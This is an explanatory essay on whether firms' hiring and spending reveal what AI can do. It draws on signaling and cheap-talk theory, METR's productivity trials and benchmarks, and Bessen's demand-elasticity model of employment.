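# Hiring and spending as evidence of what AI can do

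## Why look at what organizations do instead of what they say about AI?

Hiring and spending decisions are evidence of what artificial intelligence can do, and they often seem to conflict with other evidence. Companies that make AI report that it writes most of their code, yet they keep hiring engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* counts nearly twice as many Anthropic job postings in 2026 as in 2025.

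One could disbelieve firms' claims about AI and trust their hiring instead, since a firm can say anything in a press release but has to pay its engineers every month. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what the claims and the payroll are each supposed to measure.

### Capability, uplift and realized value

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up well, whether or not anybody uses it that way. Uplift is the ratio of what a person or team produces with AI to what they produce without it. Realized value is what an organization gains from AI after subtracting all the costs of using it, such as checking the output and fitting the tool into existing work. People often treat the three as interchangeable, but they can differ greatly.

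Suppose a real estate agency has one clerk, who spends four hours on each house for sale: two and a half hours visiting and measuring it, one hour writing the description, and half an hour getting the owner to approve the text. The agency buys an AI system that writes a description as good as hers in one minute, so the system's capability at this task is high. She still has to compare the text with her notes, which takes fourteen minutes. Her uplift is fourfold on the writing (60 minutes against 15), but only about 1.2 on the whole job (4 hours against 3.25). If she handles eight houses a week, this frees six hours a week. The agency gains from those hours only if she has something useful to do with them. If she doesn't, and her salary stays the same, the agency is worse off by the price of the subscription.

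An unimpressive tool can also be valuable. Suppose a crude program only compares the number of bedrooms in each listing with the number in the public records. It would slow the clerk down by a few minutes per house, so her uplift would be slightly below one. But if it catches one false listing a year that would have cost the agency a sale and a lawsuit, it is worth more than the excellent writer.

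The same gaps show up in real software work. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of releases (finished versions that go out to users) by only 30%. Neither figure measures how valuable the extra releases were to the people who paid for them.

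Each kind of evidence about AI tends to reflect a different one of these quantities. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, measures capability. A self-report, a person's or firm's own estimate of how much AI helps, is usually an attempt to state uplift. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have with no AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Hiring and spending respond mainly to realized value, or to what managers believe it to be, because that is what eventually shows in the accounts. So continued hiring doesn't show that a high benchmark score is wrong. On one Anthropic test, which asks a model to make a small training program run faster, the best model averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while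 a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. That result is compatible with a long list of open jobs, because making a specified program faster is a small part of the company's work.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists had a theory of learning from people's choices long before anyone sold AI. In 1938 Paul Samuelson wanted to start from people's purchases. Economists had explained purchases using utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody could observe. Newer theories had replaced utility with the rates at which a person would trade one good for another, but Samuelson pointed out that people cannot identify those rates by introspection any better than they can utility. By 1948 he was calling his idea revealed preference, writing that the consumer "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that pattern is consistent.

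An observer can infer a shopper's preferences by comparing what she bought with what else she could have afforded. Suppose that at prices p she buys basket x, and that basket y would have cost no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y. Her choice reveals that she prefers x to y. The theory then rules out her buying y at any other prices at which she could afford x. If she buys y anyway, her choices contradict each other, and an observer cannot infer a stable preference from them.

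Samuelson's shopper knows what coffee tastes like, so an observer can infer what she wants from what she buys. But when a firm buys AI, an observer can already guess that it wants, roughly, profit. The purchase is instead evidence of what the firm's managers believe about the product, and they can be wrong.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) helps explain why a purchase or a hire should be better evidence of belief than a statement. Spence considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be, either before hiring or immediately afterward. He wrote that where people have little incentive to report truthfully, "one must look for other means by which information transfers take place", and he proposed education as one such means.

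In his worked example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is below 1 if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is above 1 if y* is less than 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, the education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, and either would get 1 without it. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer can tell the groups apart by it.

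A costly signal is informative because it would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false. If education cost more productive and less productive workers the same, they would all make the same choice, and a diploma would carry no information, however expensive it was. A company that claims its AI can do the work of ten engineers and then goes without those engineers loses little if the claim is true and a great deal if it is false. A press release making the same claim costs about the same either way. Spence also noted that people who get an education need not think of it as signaling. Similarly, a manager who leaves a post unfilled is usually not trying to signal anything about AI, which is part of the evidence's appeal.

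A press release is a form of cheap talk, a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver whose action, based on the sender's report, affects them both. It shows that cheap talk can still carry information, but the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth falls. The talk conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer.

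Suppose a vendor knows the quality of its product on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the buyer wants to match spending to quality. The vendor always wants spending to be 0.1 higher than the buyer does, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the buyer believed exact figures, a vendor with a product of quality 0.5 would report 0.6, so a buyer who understands this will not believe them. In the model's most informative outcome, the vendor can credibly convey only whether quality is above or below 0.3. If the gap in interests shrinks to 0.02, the vendor can convey up to five grades of quality. At a gap of 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when interests are the same and nothing when they are exactly opposed.

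In one week of May 2026, an Anthropic co-founder spoke of a real possibility that AI would displace labor on a very large scale, and OpenAI's chief executive said he had been wrong to expect so many entry-level office jobs to be gone by now, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Both companies have products to sell and governments to persuade, and a listener cannot tell from the statements alone which of them is better informed.

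Companies can't lie freely in everything they say, though. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless lying as one extreme of a continuum. At the other extreme, people can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. An audited revenue figure is near that second extreme, a conference remark is near the first, and what an executive tells investors about AI is somewhere in between.

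### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument for watching what organizations do. It has four premises:

1. Decisions about staff and spending cost money, so an organization that misjudges AI pays for the mistake.
2. The people who make these decisions know how well AI works in their own organization.
3. They act on that knowledge.
4. Nothing else drives the decisions strongly enough to hide the effect of AI.

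If all four premises hold, outsiders can learn about AI's realized value more reliably from organizations' hiring and spending than from their statements. Inferring AI's capability from its realized value takes a further step, as the real estate agency example shows. Each premise is a factual claim, and the relevant evidence differs for each.

Spending is better evidence of what AI can do when organizations suffer the consequences of a bad purchase. We can judge whether they do by how large the AI bill is compared with the firm's other spending, how soon the consequences arrive, and whether anyone reverses course. Axios reported that Uber's chief operating officer called AI costs "harder to justify" some weeks after a colleague had used up the 2026 technology budget on AI. Cancelled contracts and rehired staff are also evidence that organizations face consequences. A purchase too small for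 anyone to review is weak evidence of what AI can do, even when thousands of firms make it.

Testing whether decision-makers know how well AI works for them requires comparing their estimates with an independent measurement, such as a controlled trial or records of what a team delivered. Accounts from people lower in the organization also help. Narayanan and Kapoor relay a suggestion by Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, that chief executives are especially prone to overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype themselves and never see the other 90% of the work. If many executives err in the same direction, adding more firms to the sample will not correct the error.

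Timing matters most in judging whether a firm acted on knowledge of what AI can do. A firm that tries a tool, measures the result and then changes its hiring has acted on what it learned, while a firm that changes its hiring first has acted on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Detailed records from inside a single company can show the order of events better than a survey. For instance, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours that AI agents worked with the company's hiring and the qualities its hiring managers were looking for.

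To show that nothing else is hiding AI's effect, researchers need to compare firms that differ in little besides their use of AI, compare occupations more and less exposed to it, or compare what happened with what earlier trends would have predicted. Any single decision is easy to explain in other ways. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in the spring of 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of capital expenditure on AI for the year, and a former Microsoft executive told Axios that layoffs can offset what AI costs. If that was Meta's reason, it cut the jobs to help pay for data centers, and the cuts are not evidence that AI could do the work.

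### Staffing, procurement and capital investment

The Meta case involves two decisions that point at different things, and the argument applies to them differently.

Staffing decisions (whom to hire, which posts to leave empty, whom to let go) mostly reflect how useful AI is now, or how useful managers think it is, though with a delay. They also depend partly on forecasts. Spence described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because the employer commits before learning what the worker can do, and a firm that expects AI to take over a job in two years has a reason not to fill it today. Forecasts matter more for a permanent post that needs long training than for a six-month contract.

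Of the three, procurement, meaning the purchase of AI subscriptions and computing services from outside suppliers, comes closest to measuring how useful AI is now. Many of these contracts run by the month or charge by use, so a disappointed buyer can stop. Axios noted in the same report that Microsoft was winding down some of its licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Fortune linked to their cost. But firms also pay to experiment, and spending on a trial shows only that they are curious about a tool.

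Capital investment, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, reflects beliefs about the future. A data center takes years to build and more years to pay for itself, so a company that finds today's models nearly useless could still sensibly build one if it expects much better models by the time the building opens. A company could also find today's models excellent and hold off because it thinks there is already enough capacity to run them. Most of this money comes from companies that sell AI or rent out the computers it runs on, and they earn it back only if other organizations keep buying for years after the investment.

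## How far can self-reports and benchmarks be trusted?

Hiring and spending would matter less as evidence if people could accurately estimate how much AI helps them, or if test scores showed how well an AI would do at work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done much of the research on both questions.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR with 16 experienced developers of open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided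 for each task whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they worked on 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or by splitting one job into several. The researchers computed

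S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast an S of −24%. After finishing, they believed it had been −20%. The trial's result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. Outside experts did no better in advance: economists predicted −39% and machine learning specialists −38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the sample was only sixteen people and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed.

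The developers timed their own work, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, and any estimate of uplift depends on that number. An executive who estimates a whole firm's productivity gain has to guess that number for thousands of people.

The slowdown is now a dated result. The trial measured it with tools from February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers knew their code very well and their projects had strict quality standards. The trial still shows that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

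The trial also shows that behavior can be misleading evidence of whether AI helps. The developers were free not to use AI when they expected it not to help, but they mostly used it, and on average they finished later. They were paid by the hour, so the lost time did not reduce their income. Their choices reflected a mistaken belief that AI would help.

### An experiment that developers would not join

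METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) analyzed the whole sample and found a 6% time saving.

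METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they brought. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five. With AI, all ten would take 11 hours instead of 20, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the first five to an experiment, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if the researchers randomly assign AI use correctly.

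Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than the measured one, but notes that the selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

TFD tried to estimate the effect of the missing data by assuming that half the data was missing and resembled the cases with the largest savings. These assumptions, which deliberately leaned high, gave a saving of about 20%. The estimate still extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to submit. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If many of the missing tasks were like that, even 20% is too low.

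Developers' refusals to join the trial also reveal their preferences. Suppose a developer would spend ten hours a week on her project anyway. Joining would earn her $500 a week but bar her from using AI for about half the work. If she declines, then using AI for those five hours and avoiding the study's paperwork are together worth at least $500 a week to her.

METR believes that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 also kept people away. Some developers may be attached to AI more for comfort than for output. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Developers had also misjudged AI's effect on their speed before, but a person who misjudges a 20% difference could still notice a tenfold one. The refusals are fairly strong evidence that by late 2025 AI saved a lot of time on some tasks, but weak evidence about the average.

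The more people dislike working without a tool, the harder it is to recruit them for an experiment in which some participants must do so. Their reluctance is behavioral evidence that they value the tool, but it also weakens the experiment.

### Faster, or more valuable?

With its trial running into problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value, which earlier surveys had tended to merge. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how much more useful the work was with AI to the person, the team or its leadership.

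The median answer on speed was 3x, while the medians on three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of those value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

Speedups exceed gains in value because people take on tasks that AI has made quicker. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week as usual and uses the other four to have an AI build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9x. But the academic would not have built the website without AI, and it may have little value to anyone.

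METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's staff surveys count their gains in this way. If so, the 4x median in Anthropic's March 2026 poll would overstate how much more the staff were achieving.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the bias their colleagues had documented, or overcorrected, or they may simply do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

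METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, and METR thought that case was better described as more output than as more valuable output.

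The median survey participant would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. The figure fits the other answers surprisingly well, because a self-employed person whose work is worth 1.4 times as much with AI would lose about 29% of her income without it (1 − 1/1.4).

METR nevertheless calls this evidence weak. Claude had estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. The answers varied wildly, and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because employers get most of the value of faster work. The main weakness is that nobody had to pay. METR suggests repeating the exercise with a real chance that participants lose their tools for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

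Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI, which would bias the sample.

Companies can also use self-reports to argue that their AI is limited. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, but found that the survey itself was weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

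Later that year METR tried a different method at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks studying performance data, computing use and staffing as well as surveys. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot retrace much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative.

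Records of finished work give another check on how fast people feel they are working. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million runs of its automated software building and testing service across thousands of teams. Runs rose 59%, but for the median team, runs on the main branch, the version a team ships from, fell 7%. Developers on such a team could truthfully say they were writing code faster. The figures don't isolate the effect of AI, but they are what one would expect if AI sped up writing code without speeding up review and testing.

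### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark avoids the developers' mistake because it records whether the AI solves a task, so nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. The best-known benchmark result about work is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

To estimate it, METR has skilled people attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the AI succeeds on a task that takes people t hours is

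P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If β were 1, an AI with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed four times in five only on tasks of up to four hours, which is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job that one can safely hand over.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

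METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

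Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI, two-minute tasks are nearly as difficult as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An AI with a horizon of 27 hours also can't necessarily do three days of your job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

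The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who tried it on only one kind of task could reasonably conclude that it was excellent or useless, depending on the task.

Data from work inside AI companies gives much shorter task lengths than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark results. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, it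 puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios depend on how one extrapolates, and staff choose which tasks to hand to an agent, so the benchmarks and the internal data don't measure the same thing. But a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone, and it is in the direction that METR's own caveats would predict.

Automatic scoring hides some of the difference between passing a benchmark and producing usable work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on its fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the fixes that had passed, citing code quality and broken conventions. Maintainers also reject or send back people's work, so the rejection rate is not the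 AI's error rate. But a fix that passes the tests may still be unfit to use, and employers pay for usable work.

Some work has no automatic test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because companies train AI with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and works best where a program can tell good answers from bad ones, as in coding and mathematics.

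A benchmark can also show what a model is able to do without showing how dependably it does it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is

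C(c,4) / C(6,4),

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. With five right answers this gives 5/15, so one slip in six tries brings the score for that question down to a third. Multiplying the scores of the four variants gives the score for the group.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged about 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

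These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had gotten wrong. The human testers got about 91% of the final benchmark's original questions right, less than the best models' single-try scores, but the researchers did not test people for consistency in the same way.

Still, dependability greatly affects what AI is worth to a firm. If the real estate agency's AI gets 49 descriptions out of 50 right, the clerk still has to check all 50, because she doesn't know which one is wrong. Raising the score from 98% to 99% would save her little time, but raising it enough that she could stop checking would save all the time she spends on it. An employer might therefore see little benefit through years of rising scores and then a great deal at once.

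### A result that anyone can check

Some evidence of what AI can do doesn't depend on an honest self-report or a well-designed benchmark. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. It says that a certain function equals zero only at a known set of points and on one line. The location of these zeros governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

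The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own computer checks and confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on November 25.

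Anthropic profits when people think Claude is powerful, so its word alone would be weak evidence. That doesn't matter here, because a skeptic can run the proof checker. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they only need to read the statement and its definitions, not the millions of lines of proof.

No firm's hiring had shown that AI could do this, and it probably could not have, because companies don't employ staff to prove the Riemann hypothesis and so had no such jobs to cut. Someone following Anthropic's job advertisements in 2026 could easily have concluded that Claude was less capable than the company said.

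A defender of hiring data could rightly reply that the proof is not evidence of realized value. It is also limited evidence of uplift, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and nobody knows how long a mathematician would have needed alone. One success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail, or what they cost.

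But the reply includes the concession that hiring and spending can't show that a capability is missing. Anyone who concluded from steady hiring in the autumn of 2026 that AI could not do top-tier original mathematics would have been wrong, and one checkable file was enough to show this.

But the proof is not representative of what AI can do in other fields. Mathematics is unusual because a checker can verify almost everything that matters about an answer. In software, tests verify only part of what matters, as the rejected fixes show. When a firm negotiates with a supplier or decides which product to build, there may be no automatic check at all. Automatic checking also makes AI easier to train, so the strongest public evidence of capability comes from the fields where AI is likely to be furthest ahead. For other work, the decisions of people who have tried AI on it may be among the few kinds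 of evidence available, though those decisions are sometimes mistaken.

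## If AI were much more capable, would firms hire fewer people?

Even managers who judged AI's abilities correctly might not hire fewer people as it improved. When each engineer produces more, software costs less to make, and if the price falls, customers buy more of it. The firm then needs fewer engineers per product but has more products to build. Whether it ends up with more or fewer engineers depends largely on how much more customers buy at the lower price, which has little to do with how good the AI is.

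### Productivity, prices and jobs

The economist Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, worked this out for an industry in which labor is the only input. If each of L workers makes A units, output is A × L. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the labor in each unit, so p = w/A, where w is the wage. If customers buy an amount D(p) at that price, the industry needs

L = D(p) / A

workers. How much D(p) grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, sales grow in proportion to A^e. Each worker makes A times as much as before, so employment changes in proportion to

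A^(e−1).

Suppose AI doubles what each worker makes, so that A = 2 and the price halves. If e is 0.5, unit sales rise by 41%, and the industry needs about 29% fewer workers. If e is 1, unit sales double and employment stays the same. If e is 1.5, unit sales nearly triple, and the industry needs about 41% more workers.

Headcount alone is therefore not enough to work out A. If employment falls by about 20%, workers may have become 1.25 times as productive in a market where sales don't respond to price, or ten times as productive in a market where e is 0.9. If e is 1, headcount stays flat whatever A is.

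Measuring output as well as headcount would solve the problem, because A is output divided by headcount. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) does this for American software. The US had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Employment still rose because total output grew faster, by 9.3% a year.

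If lower prices explained all the growth in output, those rates would imply an elasticity, e, of about 1.5. Rising incomes and other factors probably explain some of the growth, so the true elasticity may be lower. The productivity figure is also a rough guide to AI's contribution, because it covers only three years, includes every other improvement in how people make software, and depends on how well statisticians adjust software spending for changes in price and quality.

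Demand that is elastic now may become inelastic. Bessen's earlier paper estimated that the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982. His explanation is that people value some uses of cloth highly, such as a first set of clothes, and others less, such as curtains. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many new uses worthwhile. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all the cloth they want. In the 19th century, output per worker in cotton rose almost 30-fold while consumption rose 100-fold, so employment grew. By the late 20th century, further productivity gains mostly eliminated jobs.

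Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think demand for software is far from being met, because nearly all office work could use more of it. Demand for other white-collar work is harder to predict. Fortune (2026) asked whether cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations would bring in new customers, or whether most people who wanted them were already getting them.

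The formula also assumes that firms lower their prices when their costs fall. A company without serious competitors could keep its price the same. Its sales would then not rise, and doubling productivity would halve the number of workers it needed. In a competitive market, the first firm to use AI well could take customers from its rivals and hire more people while the industry as a whole employed fewer. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, give this as one reason effects on individual firms may not match effects on the whole market.

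*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whether demand is elastic or not, but unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5 and by 0.3 points when it is 8. In Bessen's model, an elasticity of 1.5 would have raised employment, so the break-even value of 1 doesn't apply to every model. In both models, equally capable AI can lead to very different headcounts.

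### Why coding ten times faster isn't ten times the output

An observer who knew A still couldn't tell how capable the AI is, because AI speeds up only some of what a worker does. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer spends 30% of her time coding and an AI does 80% of that coding ten times faster. The AI speeds up 24% of her job (0.3 × 0.8). In every 100 hours of work, that part shrinks from 24 hours to 2.4, and the other 76 hours don't change. She now needs 78.4 hours for what used to take 100, so her output is only about 1.28 times what it was.

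In general, if AI makes a share s of the job k times faster, output per worker rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

The result depends heavily on how much of the job is coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper in which estimates of that share ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. Using 9% instead of 30% gives a result of 1.07, and using 61% gives 1.78.

A faster AI would barely help this engineer. If it did its 24% of the job instantly, her output would rise 1.32 times instead of 1.28. An AI that could do more of the job would help far more:

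| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output per engineer if AI is 10 times faster | Output per engineer if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.28× | 1.32× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |
| 100% | 10× | no limit |

An uplift of 1.28, or 28%, is near the top of the 15% to 30% that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for most experiments in real workplaces. Under the employment formula, it would mean 11% fewer engineers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 13% more at 1.5. A firm can easily gain or lose that many engineers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in interest rates or a failed product.

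In the bottom rows of the table, if AI is instant, going from 90% of the job to 99% multiplies output per engineer by ten, even though the share of tasks AI can do rises by only nine percentage points. So AI could take over most of a job with modest effects on staffing, then have very large effects as it took over the rest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within years. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he used the Jevons paradox to discuss AI that automates 90% of a job. The paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can raise the total amount people use, as happened with coal when steam engines improved. This requires an elasticity (e) above 1. With 90% automation and a tenfold speedup, the formula gives 2.3 times as many workers if e is 1.5, and 56% fewer if e is 0.5.

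The employment formula stops working at 100% automation, unless someone still has to supervise the AI. Bessen's model deals with technology that makes workers more productive, and he leaves out automation that replaces them completely. If making a product takes no human labor, higher sales create no jobs making it, so elastic demand protects those jobs only while some of the work still needs people.

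### How much of the extra code reaches users?

The bottleneck calculation predicts low pass-through, which means only a small share of a gain on one task reaches final output. Three studies of software development have measured pass-through using records of developers' work rather than developers' own estimates.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today are using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) rose by as much as 180%. The number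 of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%, about a sixth of the increase in commits.

The eightfold increase in lines of code that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also comes from this study, but it measures only the effect of the second generation of tools, which raised releases by 20%. All three generations together raised lines of code about 17-fold.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), a stage's output is

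Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code that arrives and H is the human effort. When X and H are both 1, so is Y. Doubling the code raises Y to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26.

Some of the releases may also have little value. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them. It's also possible that people don't want many more apps, in which case demand for this kind of software is less elastic than the optimists assume. The marketplaces don't include software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses,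 and demand for that software could be quite different.

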